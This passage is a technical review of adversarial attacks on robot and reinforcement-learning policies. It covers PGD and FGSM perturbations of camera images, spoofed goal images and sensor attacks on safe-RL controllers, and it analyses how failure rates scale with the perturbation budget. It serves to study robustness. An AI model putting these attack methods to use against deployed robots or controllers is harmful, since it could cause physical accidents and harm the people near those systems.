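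When a system can end in one of several lasting states, the boundary between their starting points may itself be fractal. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) measures this in a model of connected nerve cells. The share of starting points whose outcome changes under a disturbance of size ε grows as

$$\varrho(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\,u} .$$

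For a smooth boundary, u is 1, and a disturbance ten times smaller changes a tenth as many outcomes. In the nerve-cell model, reducing the share tenfold required a disturbance about 400,000 (10^5.6) times smaller, so u is about 0.18. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) describes a more extreme case from an ecological model, where the regions leading to different outcomes are so finely mixed that even a large gain in precision barely improves the prediction, and in the limit u = 0 does not improve it.

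If a robot had such boundaries between success and failure, some episodes would fail at extremely small budgets, and the attack's success rate would then rise very slowly over many powers of ten, with no sharp threshold. In a sweep from 1/255 to 16/255, the curve could look nearly flat and stay well below 100%, which is easy to mistake for saturation or a weak attack.

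## Budget sweeps on robots and reinforcement-learning controllers

Models of repeated decisions allow almost any success curve, from a sharp threshold to a rise spread over many powers of ten, so experiments are needed to show which shapes trained policies produce. Huang and colleagues ran the first ones in 2017. They attacked policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to play four Atari games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used three training algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C, with up to three policies for each game and algorithm. Each policy took the last four screen images as input, and the attacker applied FGSM to those images. Each reported score is an average over ten runs.

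In many cases, a budget of 0.001 cut the score by at least half. The 50% point for these policies is therefore at or below 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, whereas most later robot studies start at 1/255 or 2/255. This result puts an upper limit on the threshold but does not show how steep the curve is. Policies trained with DQN were the most fragile, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

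Perturbations did less harm when they were computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm instead of on the target policy, and less still when the other policy came from a different algorithm. Attacks did the most harm when they could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. In one Pong example, the best perturbation of this kind added a second ball below the real one.

### Policies that imitate demonstrations

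*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of policy that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. A simulated robot arm had to lift a cube (Lift), move a can into a bin (Can) or fit a square nut onto a rod (Square). The attacker computed a single perturbation in advance, called a universal perturbation, and added it to every camera image.

Vanilla behaviour cloning maps an image directly to an action, and LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and picks the best one. The other two are a diffusion policy and VQ-BeT, a transformer that picks from a learned set of movements. On the Lift task with a budget of 16/256, their success rates were as follows:

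| Policy | No attack | Universal perturbation | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% | 7% | 100% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% | 0% | 41% |
| IBC | 76% | 69% | 76% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% | 41% | 100% |

On this task, Kalra and colleagues also doubled the budget repeatedly up to 32/256, with 150 runs per policy at each budget. Vanilla behaviour cloning and LSTM-GMM lost most of their success at small budgets. VQ-BeT and the diffusion policy held out longer, and IBC declined least, with a curve close to a plateau. Because the budget doubled at each step, the results can't show how wide a range of budgets the early falls covered.

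The averages for the diffusion policy and VQ-BeT hide large differences between random seeds. Each average covers three seeds with 50 starting positions per seed. For the diffusion policy, the standard deviation between seeds was 34 points, so the highest and lowest seeds differed by at least 59 points. Chance differences among 50 starting positions would produce a standard deviation of only about seven points, so something that all 50 runs of a seed shared, such as the perturbation or the trained network, must have caused the larger spread. The average over three seeds could therefore change gradually even if each seed collapsed suddenly at a different budget.

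IBC's plateau has at least two possible explanations. Kalra and colleagues suggest that sampling many candidate actions gives the policy redundancy against a fixed perturbation. Their attack may also be poorly suited to IBC, because it only worsened the network's score for the demonstrator's action, without computing which action the policy would choose instead. Results on the Can and Square tasks don't help decide between these explanations, because IBC succeeded in at most 2% of runs on them even without an attack.

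The other four policies had success rates of 0% to 5% on Can and Square under the same 16/256 budget. These tasks need more precise movements, so a smaller error can cause failure, and the threshold should be lower than on Lift. The attack was also less effective when it wasn't computed on the exact network being attacked. When Kalra and colleagues computed the perturbation on one diffusion policy and applied it to a separately trained one, the second policy's success rate on Lift was 97%, compared with 47% in the direct attack.

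### OpenVLA and world-action models

In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report the steepest rise between neighbouring budgets. They attacked OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten robot-arm tasks. They ran each task 50 times per budget, for a total of 2,000 episodes at each budget. The attacker could use only the model's image-processing part, and ran PGD at each step to make that part's output as different as possible from its output for the clean image.

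Without an attack, the robot failed in 23.5% of episodes. If F₀ is this baseline rate and F is the failure rate under attack, the attack causes failure in a fraction (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀) of the episodes that would otherwise succeed.

| Budget | PGD steps | Failure under attack | Failure under random noise | Share of successful episodes broken by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 39.15% | 24.25% | 20% |
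| 4/255 | 4 | 90.70% | 25.15% | 88% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 100% | 23.93% | 100% |

Raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 thus increased the share of episodes the attack breaks from a fifth to nearly nine tenths. But the number of PGD steps also doubled, so the attacker searched twice as long. At 4/255, going from four steps to six raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 100%, the same rate as with twice the budget and eight steps. The curve therefore reflects both the larger budget and the longer search. If the search were equally thorough at every budget, the whole curve would probably lie further to the left, and it could be steeper or flatter.

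The set of long tasks had the steepest rise. After correcting for ordinary failures, the attack broke 26% of the long-task episodes at 2/255 and 98% at 4/255. In the other three sets, it broke 18% to 21% at 2/255 and 85% to 87% at 4/255. This difference fits the models of feedback, since longer episodes give errors more time to build up. But the long tasks are also harder, with an ordinary failure rate of 46%, so length may not be the only cause.

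Restricting the attack to the tenth of the image that received the most model attention barely changed the curve, with failure rates of 39.1% at 2/255 and 91.4% at 4/255. Under Godfrey and colleagues' scaling rule, limiting it to a random tenth of the pixels would have raised the threshold about tenfold. Choosing pixels by attention evidently made up for almost all of the lost access.

*BadWAM* covers a wider range of budgets on the same benchmark, with 800 episodes for each main result. Its targets are world-action models, which predict both future camera images and the robot's next actions. The attacker sees only the model's outputs and tests 16 slightly altered images each time the robot plans its next movements. The attacker favours perturbations that change the planned actions a lot while changing the predicted future as little as possible.

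The study expresses brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, so its budgets of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.20 correspond to about 1.3/255, 8/255 and 25/255. At these budgets, success was 97.3%, 63.0% and 0% for one model and 96.9%, 67.0% and 0% for another. Success fell by about five points per brightness level up to 8/255, and by a little under four points per level from there to 25/255. These averages suggest a gradual decline, but success could still have collapsed suddenly between 8/255 and 25/255.

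Tasks also failed at different budgets. At 8/255, the average success rate of these two models was still above 60%, but 17.5% to 25% of the tasks, depending on the model and attack goal, already had success rates of 25% or less. The pooled curve is therefore probably flatter than the curve for a typical task. The effect also varied by benchmark. A version of the attack that ignored the predicted future lowered success on LIBERO by 32 to 53 points across three models, but by only 7 to 18 points on RoboTwin, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

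The recorded actions suggest that failures built up over time. The attack shifted the planned actions throughout each episode, and the total shift was much larger in failed episodes than in successful ones. In one example, the robot began the task sensibly, then drifted off course, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second object it needed.

### A planner with a false goal

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete curve, from attacks on LeWorldModel. To plan, the model encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, each as a list of 192 numbers, then searches for actions whose predicted result comes closest to the goal's list. In the main task, Push-T, a disc must push a T-shaped block into the position shown in the goal picture.

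The attacker alters only the goal picture, once, before the run starts. They use PGD to search for a perturbation that gives the picture the same encoding as a scene with the block about 17 pixels from its goal position, roughly twice the distance the task tolerates. The planner then works towards the wrong position. At every budget, Bhosikar and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps, scaled the step size with the budget, refined the result into a valid 8-bit image and replayed the same episodes. This avoids the main problem with the OpenVLA sweep.

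They ran 300 episodes per budget on Push-T and 250 on each of three other tasks. Two-Room requires an agent to reach a target position, Reacher moves a jointed arm into a given pose, and Cube moves a cube. For comparison, they gave the planner an unperturbed picture of the false goal to measure how much damage a perfect deception would do.

| Task | No attack | Random noise, 8/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Unperturbed false goal |
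|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 87.7% | 62.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Two-Room | 86.0% | 87.2% | 43.6% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 32.4% | 38.4% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 60.4% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 20.4% | 17.6% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 70.8% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 50.0% | 55.6% |

Attack success on Push-T rose gradually with the budget. Task success was 79.0% at 1/255. If the drop from 87.0% to 18.3% is taken as the full effect, the attack achieved 12% of it at 1/255, 36% at 2/255, 80% at 4/255 and 96% at 8/255. It therefore reached 10% of the effect below 1/255, half between 2/255 and 4/255, and 90% above 4/255, so the transition from 10% to 90% is more than 3/255 wide.

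On the other three tasks, most of the drop had happened by 2/255, the smallest tested budget. At that budget, the attack achieved 89% of its full effect on Two-Room and Cube and 72% on Reacher. At larger budgets, Two-Room and Cube stayed nearly flat and Reacher declined slowly. No budgets below 2/255 were tested, so it is unknown whether the drop in that range was gradual or sudden.

Cube's plateau is high because many episodes did not depend on the altered goal. In 73% of all episodes, the cube started close enough to the true goal. In the remaining 67 episodes, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time without an attack and 28.4% at 8/255. An attack can therefore fool a network almost completely and still leave the success rate above 50%.

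Altering the live camera images instead of the goal picture gave a similar plateau on Two-Room. Success was 86.0% without an attack, 55.2% at 2/255, 46.4% at 4/255 and 48.0% at 8/255. Feeding the controller an unperturbed stream of false images gave 44.8%, so the attack had almost reached its limit by 4/255. The rise from 46.4% to 48.0% is well within chance for 250 episodes. Random noise at 8/255 left success at 86.4%.

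Bhosikar and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved the goal's encoding, which helps explain the gradual Push-T curve. The attack closed 52% of the squared distance to the false goal's encoding at 2/255, 86% at 4/255 and 97% at 8/255. Failures increased at much the same rate, so pass/fail scoring did not produce a jump.

Making the block end up at a false goal position requires a larger budget than making the task fail. To check where the encoder placed the block, the researchers trained a separate network to read the block's position from the encoding. At 4/255, the network's reading was closer to the false position than to the true one in 24% of images when the false goal was 35 pixels away, compared with 73% when it was 17 pixels away. But planning success was lower for the more distant goal, at 25.0% compared with 32.3%. The task tolerates an error of only about nine pixels,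 so shifting the reading partway towards a distant false goal is enough to cause failure. For the 17-pixel goal, the share of episodes in which the block finished nearer to the false position than to the true one rose from 6% at 1/255 to 65% at 8/255.

### Safety costs

Other studies of controllers add up a cost over each episode instead of recording success or failure. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on controllers trained with rewards for progress and limits on unsafe behaviour. In the "Run" tasks, a simulated car or drone incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it breaks a speed limit or leaves a corridor. In the "Circle" tasks, the cost is for crossing a safety boundary. Each episode lasts at most 300 steps, so the total cost cannot exceed 300.

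The attacker cannot inspect or query the controller. It uses 20 recordings of safe runs and practice in a copy of the task to build models of safe states, the vehicle's motion and a similar controller. PGD then uses these models to search for a perturbation that should lead to an unsafe next state. The budgets apply to sensor readings in their original units, so they cannot be compared with brightness levels. The mean costs over 50 episodes per budget were as follows.

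| Task | No attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0.10 | 1.88 | 58.5 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 8.68 | 65.6 | 256.14 |
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 80.60 | 96.8 | 124.80 |

On CarRun, cost rises faster as the budget grows, but it does not jump. For every 0.01 of budget, cost rises by about 11 between 0.05 and 0.10 and by about 20 between 0.10 and 0.20. It rises 136-fold as the budget quadruples from 0.05 to 0.20, but this ratio exaggerates the steepness because the starting value is close to zero. The published graph also makes the rise look steeper because its budget axis is not to scale.

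The attack's weakness at small budgets explains part of the acceleration. Random noise did more damage than the attack at a budget of 0.05 on CarRun and at 0.05 and 0.10 on DroneRun. In a separate test of 20 DroneRun episodes at 0.10, uniform noise produced a mean cost of 128.8, about twice the attack's 65.6. An ideal attacker could have used the same noise, so the worst case at 0.10 must be at least that high. With 128.8 in place of 65.6, the DroneRun cost rises by about 13 for every 0.01 of budget, from 0 to 0.10 and from 0.10 to 0.20. An attack with access to the controller's gradients reached 267.1 at 0.10, more than the original attack reached at 0.20.

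The threshold also depends on the controller's margin of safety. Fan and colleagues tested CarRun controllers that were trained with a different method and drove more slowly. These controllers incurred no cost under attack at budgets up to 0.10 and only 29 to 68 at 0.20. If a controller normally drives just below the speed limit, a small perturbation is enough to make it exceed the limit, and it may then do so in many steps at once. The thresholds of individual steps could therefore cluster, although the study did not measure them.

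In DroneCircle, total cost can fall while the attack gets more harmful. Mean total cost rose from 27.18 at a budget of 0.01 to 54.82 at 0.05, but was down to 43.2 at 0.10. The total is the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, and larger perturbations ended more runs early. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, while the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At 0.264 per step, a run has to last 208 steps to reach a total of 54.82. Fan and colleagues' main graph stops at a budget of 0.05, so it shows only the rise.

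On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, cost (a score that counts only speeding) rose from 0.01 without an attack to 7.73 at a budget of 0.003, the smallest tested, and then to 11.93 at 0.007. More than half of the measured rise had therefore happened by the smallest budget, and the rest was gradual. A car that leaves the road or crashes ends its run without adding to the cost, so the curve is a poor measure of the most serious failures. The reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest budget, so an observer who watched only the reward would have missed the attack.

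Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, altering the encoded camera image and the measured speed and turning rate. At a budget of 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. When the attack had access to the controller's gradients, it succeeded in all 5 runs at 0.1 and all 9 at 0.2. These results suggest that the gradient-based attack had reached its maximum success rate by 0.1, but they don't show the shape of its curve at smaller budgets.

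### When a larger budget does less harm

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked teams of agents that have to cooperate safely. They altered the observations of only some agents in each team. For one training algorithm, WCMASAC, the attack was strongest at a budget of about 0.06 with two or three compromised agents, and between 0.04 and 0.06 with one. Larger budgets did not reliably increase the cost.

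An ideal attacker never does worse with more budget, so the fluctuation must come from the search or from chance. The attack relies on a network that estimates future reward or cost, and its estimates may be poor for actions that were rare in its training. Results also vary widely by chance. In a robot-hand task with a budget of 0.06 and three compromised agents, the strongest attack on WCMASAC produced a mean cost of 26.3 with a standard deviation of 12.7, compared with a mean of 7.2 without an attack.

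Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the extra cost from a single attacked step. It has the form

$$\Delta_{\text{cost}} \le K\, m^2\, \epsilon,$$

where m is the number of compromised agents and K depends on the policies and the environment. The limit grows in proportion to the budget but with the square of the number of agents. On a simulated six-agent running robot called HalfCheetah, they kept the budget at 0.08 and increased m. The cost rose for all four training algorithms, as one would expect. The formula contains no threshold, but it is only a ceiling, and the actual cost could still rise suddenly beneath it.

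### How steep the curves are

The curves are easier to compare as shares of the largest possible damage. For OpenVLA and the world-action models, that means failure in every episode that would otherwise succeed. For LeWorldModel, it is the effect of the unperturbed false goal, and for CarRun and DroneRun, it is a cost of 300. On this scale, the tested budgets put the 10%, 50% and 90% points in these ranges.

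| Curve | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA | below 2/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 | 4/255 to 8/255 |
| *BadWAM*, both models | 1.3/255 to 8/255 | 8/255 to 25/255 | 8/255 to 25/255 |
| Bhosikar and colleagues, Push-T | below 1/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 | 4/255 to 8/255 |
| Fan and colleagues, CarRun and DroneRun | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 | above 0.20 |

The transition width is at least three quarters of the threshold for Push-T and at least half for OpenVLA, CarRun and DroneRun. In the earlier model of 100 independent steps, half of which had to fail, it was only 6% of the threshold. The much more gradual curves here suggest that steps within an episode share weaknesses or that episodes differ a lot from one another.

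OpenVLA remains the best candidate for a jump. With six PGD steps instead of four at 4/255, its 90% point moves below 4/255, which removes the lower limit on the transition's width. The transition could then be narrow, but showing this would require a finer sweep with the same number of steps at every budget. None of these sweeps therefore demonstrates a jump, meaning a transition that is narrow relative to its threshold.

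Pass/fail scores do not clearly change more sharply with budget than cumulative costs do. CarRun and DroneRun have about the same minimum relative width as OpenVLA, and Push-T, a pass/fail task, has a larger one. This may be partly because each safety cost is a sum of pass/fail scores, one per step. A fair comparison would require scoring the same runs both ways at closely spaced budgets. The Atari scores help little here because they mainly show that the 50% point is often very low.

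Most of these attacks do not plan ahead over an episode. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed policy, so that it can learn to plan over the whole episode. The paper uses such attackers in simple grid worlds and on a pole-balancing task. They could also lower the measured thresholds of robot policies, and would probably help most at small budgets, where an attacker has to exploit the few steps that matter.

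### What random noise rules out

A random-noise control tests whether any disturbance of the same size would cause the failures. Noise of up to 8/255 left OpenVLA's failure rate within two points of its ordinary value and changed LeWorldModel's success rate by about one point or less. For these two models, then, the damage depends on the direction of the perturbation.

At 8/255, noise alone produced about three quarters of the drop in success that the *BadWAM* attack caused in the two world-action models. Noise lowered one model's success from 98.1% to 71.0%, and the attack lowered it to 63.0%. For the other model, noise lowered success from 98.4% to 75.2%, and the attack lowered it to 67.0%. There was no noise control at 25/255, so it is unclear how much of the complete failure at that budget depends on the attack. Noise alone also reduced LSTM-GMM's success in the Lift task from 95% to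 41%.

The usual control, uniform random noise, is also somewhat weaker than the attack at the same nominal budget. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε changes each value by ε/2 on average, whereas FGSM moves every value by the full ε, and PGD often moves many values that far. Fan and colleagues' simulations included a fairer control that moves every value by the full ε, randomly up or down. On the physical robot at a budget of 0.2, they also matched the attack's Euclidean norm, and the random perturbations caused no exits from the track in nine runs.

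A noise test would miss some errors. For the Reacher task, Bhosikar and colleagues first re-rendered the goal image with their own copy of the simulator. The arm was in the same position, but the chequered floor had shifted slightly, and this alone cut success from 56.0% to 27.3%. An experimenter who used such an image as the false goal would have attributed most of that drop to the attack. Bhosikar and colleagues therefore took Reacher's false goals from real images in the dataset.

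## Experiments that measure what happens inside the policy

A robot policy's vision encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, further layers compute on those numbers, and an action head turns the result into a movement, which changes the scene. After up to several hundred such steps, a rule determines whether the task counts as done. A sudden rise in failures as the perturbation budget grows could begin at any of these points. The encoder's output might change abruptly at some budget, the later layers might settle into a different state, or the error might grow smoothly until the gripper misses. A list of successes and failures looks the same in all these cases.

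Continuous measurements at each stage between the perturbation and the outcome can narrow down the cause of a jump. If the actions change smoothly with the budget while failures jump, the jump comes from the physical task or the scoring rule. If the actions jump too, it began at an earlier stage. For example, *BadWAM* found larger action shifts in failed episodes than in successful ones, but the shifts in the predicted camera images overlapped between the two groups. Failure therefore tracked the action output more closely than the predicted future, partly because the attack tried to leave the predictions unchanged.

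### Three policies under the same attack

Trinh and colleagues attacked three vision-language-action models that compute their actions in different ways. OpenVLA-OFT, with about 7 billion parameters, produces an action in a single pass. DeepThinkVLA, with about 3 billion, writes a short plan in words before producing an action. RD-VLA, with 0.5 billion, updates an internal state 12 times with the same layers and then produces an action. Each condition covered 40 LIBERO tasks with three seeds and five episodes per seed, 600 episodes in total.

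| Policy | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 35.2% | 18.2% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 75.5% | 49.8% | 75.0% | 55.8% |
| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 0% | 0% | 87.7% (transferred) | 65.2% (transferred) |

RD-VLA's entire transition under PGD lies below 4/255. Trinh and colleagues did not run PGD on this model at a smaller budget, so the transition's width is otherwise unknown.

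The other two models declined more gradually. Under attack, OpenVLA-OFT lost 64% of its ordinary successes at 4/255 and 81% at 8/255. A version of PGD that averages gradients over slightly shifted and brightened copies of the image brought success to zero at 16/255. The measured transition is therefore more than 4/255 wide, although half of the damage occurs below 4/255. DeepThinkVLA lost 19% of its successes at 4/255 and 46% at 8/255.

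FGSM, a one-step attack, lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate far less than PGD does. Under FGSM, the success rate was 96.2% at 2/255, between 83% and 85% from 4/255 to 16/255, and 78.8% at 32/255. The 50% point therefore lies above 32/255 under FGSM but below 4/255 under PGD. Trinh and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature in the loss, which makes the gradient at the original image a poor guide to larger perturbations.

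The FGSM average also hides an outlier. On the set of long tasks at 8/255, the mean over three seeds was 56.7% with a standard deviation of 49.1 points, which is consistent with one seed at 0% and two near 85%.

RD-VLA's success rate fell gradually under perturbations that were not computed on RD-VLA itself. When Trinh and colleagues built FGSM perturbations on DeepThinkVLA and applied them to RD-VLA, its success rate was 88.0% at 2/255, 65.2% at 8/255, 36.2% at 16/255 and 7.3% at 32/255. Under random noise, it fell from 87.5% at a standard deviation of 0.01 to 73.8% at 0.05, 54.2% at 0.1 and 14.8% at 0.2. If RD-VLA contains a switch, whether a perturbation trips it must depend on the perturbation's direction as well as its size.

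RD-VLA may also be fragile for reasons unrelated to its repeated updates. It is by far the smallest of the three, and the models differ in their training data and action heads. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with non-adversarial changes, rewording the instructions cut RD-VLA's success from 92.5% to 25.4%, while OpenVLA-OFT still reached 85.0%. The comparison includes only one model of each design, so it cannot isolate the effect of the design.

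### The attractor hypothesis

RD-VLA's success rate was zero at both 4/255 and 8/255, which doesn't show whether the smaller budget was barely enough or far more than enough. To find out, Trinh and colleagues paired each attacked run with an unattacked one and measured the straight-line distance between their seven-number actions at each step. The mean distance was 1.510 at 4/255 and 1.536 at 8/255, so doubling the budget increased it by less than 2%. DeepThinkVLA's action deviation under FGSM rose by 26% between the same budgets, and from 0.522 at 2/255 to 1.030 at 32/255.

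Trinh and colleagues propose that RD-VLA's internal state falls into an attractor. When a network applies the same update repeatedly, its state may settle at a fixed point, which the update leaves unchanged. The fixed point is an attractor if nearby states move towards it, and its basin is the set of starting states that end up there. They suggest that a large enough perturbation moves the state out of its normal basin and into a wrong attractor that hardly depends on ε. This would explain both the collapse and the lack of further change at 8/255.

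RD-VLA's design makes it plausible that the state settles. Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026) write in *Recurrent-Depth VLA* that the state starts as random noise and that each update combines it with features of the camera image and instruction. They varied the number of updates at random during training so that the state would converge from any start. In their tests without attacks, the success rate was 8.4% after one update, 40.5% after two, 84.1% after four, 92.6% after eight and 93.0% after twelve.

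Supplying the input at every update also complicates the hypothesis. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains that this design pushes a network towards a fixed point that depends on the input. An attacker who alters the image therefore changes the update itself, and with it the positions of the fixed points, rather than only moving the state into another basin. An attractor that does not depend on ε would have to stay almost in place as the input changes.

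A smooth change in the input can still cause an abrupt switch. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) uses computer-assisted proofs to show that such a change can remove an attractor in a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeated updates. The attractor meets an unstable fixed point and both vanish (a fold bifurcation), so a state that was resting there has to move somewhere else. In the Sudoku case, the vanishing attractor was a wrong answer, but the same mechanism could remove a right one.

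A one-number model shows how this would look. Let the state s follow

$$s_{k+1} = \tanh(2 s_k + u), \qquad s_0 = -1,$$

where u is the push from the perturbed input and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Negative states stand for the correct action and positive ones for a wrong action.

| Push u | State after 8 updates | State after 12 updates | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
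| 0.5 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.6 | −0.59 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The negative attractor vanishes at u = 0.533. As u crosses this value, the final state jumps from about −0.71 to near 0.99. Doubling u from 0.6 to 1.2 changes the final state by only about 0.01. An internal switch can therefore produce the pattern that Trinh and colleagues found in RD-VLA.

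Other mechanisms can produce it too, and the way Trinh and colleagues measured the deviation makes one of them likely. They compared the actions of two runs at the same time step. Once the two arms are in different places, their actions will differ at any budget, because one arm may be lifting the object while the other is still reaching for it. If one gripper is closed and the other open, the gripper command alone contributes a distance of 2 on LIBERO's scale from −1 to 1. The runs did drift far apart, with a cumulative gripper drift of about 74 metres per episode at both budgets. If this figure adds up the gap between the two grippers over at most 300 steps, the gap averaged at least 25 cm. A mean deviation of 1.5 may simply be typical when one run succeeds and the other fails.

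RD-VLA's output layer also limits how far an action can move. The network rescales its internal values to a standard overall size, then multiplies them by a fixed matrix to produce the action. The matrix acts on 896 values and has a largest stretching factor of 0.0908, so an action's length cannot exceed 0.0908 × √896, or about 2.7, if the rescaling has no learned weights of its own. Because the length is bounded, the deviation must eventually level off, whether or not there is an attractor.

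The results under random noise do not show whether the policy switches abruptly to collapsed actions. At a standard deviation of 0.2, RD-VLA's mean action deviation was 0.922, well below 1.5. Either the network produced intermediate errors, which would count against a switch, or the mean combines steps with nearly normal actions and steps with collapsed ones. The distribution of deviations across individual steps would distinguish these explanations, since a switch should produce two separate clusters.

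### The recurrence-depth test

Repeated updates could also magnify a perturbation a little each time, much as errors can grow from step to step in a closed loop. To test this, Trinh and colleagues changed the number of updates, K, and repeated the PGD attack at 8/255. They define amplification as the mean action deviation divided by the budget,

$$\rho(K) = \frac{\overline{\|\Delta a\|_2}}{\epsilon} .$$

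The prediction came from the experiments with random noise, in which RD-VLA's amplification was 8.22 times that of OpenVLA-OFT. If this difference came from 12 updates that each multiplied the amplification by the same factor, that factor would be 8.22^(1/12), or about 1.192. Going from 8 to 12 updates should then multiply the amplification by 1.192⁴, or about 2.0.

| Updates | Success, no attack | Success under attack | Amplification ρ |
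|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0% | 48.68 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0% | 48.70 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0% | 48.96 |

The measured ratio between 12 and 8 updates was 1.005. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the amplification is structural, meaning it comes from the encoder and the fixed point and does not build up with each update.

The test's weakness is its budget of 8/255, where the action deviation had already stopped growing and so had little room to show an effect of depth. For the ratio to reach 2.0, the mean deviation would have had to rise from 1.53 to about 3.06, more than the average episode's largest single-step deviation of 2.59. The amplification of 49 also depends on the budget. It is the deviation of 1.536 divided by 8/255, and the same calculation at 4/255 gives 96.

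In the one-number model, depth (the number of updates) matters only near the switch. At u = 0.6, close to the switch, the state has moved three times as far from its undisturbed value after 12 updates as after 8, because it changes slowly near the place where an attractor has just vanished. At u = 1.2, it has moved equally far after 8 and 12 updates, so a depth test there would not detect the effect.

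Even well below the threshold, 8 and 12 updates may be too similar to compare. Tur and colleagues' success rates suggest that the state has nearly settled by the eighth update. In a loop that settles, the effect of a constant disturbance also levels off, so one would expect a ratio near 1 even without an attractor or ceiling.

In the test, RD-VLA fails completely at 8/255 with only four updates, so the collapse at that budget does not require a long series of updates. Compounding could still matter below 4/255, where the collapse begins. Trinh and colleagues also did not measure the encoder's contribution separately and leave that to future work.

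### Noise added directly to the actions

Trinh and colleagues also added random noise to the arm's commands, except the gripper's, while leaving the images unchanged. This bypasses perception and computation, so it tests only how much movement error the tasks tolerate.

| Standard deviation of the noise | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 96.0% | 92.2% | 86.7% |
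| 0.05 | 91.5% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

They describe the fall between 0.1 and 0.5 as a sharp cliff, but the noise level increases fivefold over that range and they tested nothing in between. For OpenVLA-OFT and RD-VLA, an almost straight decline would fit the results as well as a cliff would. OpenVLA-OFT lost 1.6 points per 0.01 of noise between 0 and 0.1 and an average of 2.0 between 0.1 and 0.5, while RD-VLA lost 1.3 and then 1.7. Only DeepThinkVLA's decline clearly speeds up, from 0.6 to 2.0.

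The results are more useful for comparing the models. All three have their 50% point between 0.1 and 0.5, so RD-VLA is not unusually sensitive to movement errors. Its collapse under PGD must be largely due to the size or kind of action errors that the perturbed images cause.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves a command by about 1.2 on average, less than the deviation of 1.5 in RD-VLA's attacked runs. But random errors partly cancel from one step to the next, while an attack can keep pushing the arm in the same direction.

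In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well the size of action errors explains task failure. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT by placing a 50-by-50-pixel patch in the camera images, with no limit on how much the patch could change pixel brightness. They left the patch in place for a while after it began to affect the actions, then removed it and checked whether the policy could still finish the task in the remaining time. For comparison, they ran the same episodes with random action errors of the same average size.

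On the long tasks, after five chunks of eight actions (two seconds), the policy recovered in 36.2% of attacked episodes and 89.9% of episodes with random errors. To test whether persistence explained the difference, Wu and colleagues kept the random errors in one direction throughout each episode, and the policy still recovered in 87.0%. Action deviations of equal size can therefore have very different consequences, so mean deviation alone cannot predict failure.

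Every failure in these runs came from running out of time, and no object left the workspace. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly put the robot in positions from which it could not finish soon enough, without doing irreversible damage. With a longer time limit, some of the same runs might have been scored as successes.

### Displacement and tolerance in π0.5

*Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports action errors and failures at three closely spaced budgets. The attacks target π0.5, a VLA that generates actions by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers and moves them towards a finished action in five small steps, each in a direction the network computes. The robot carries out five actions, takes a new image and plans again.

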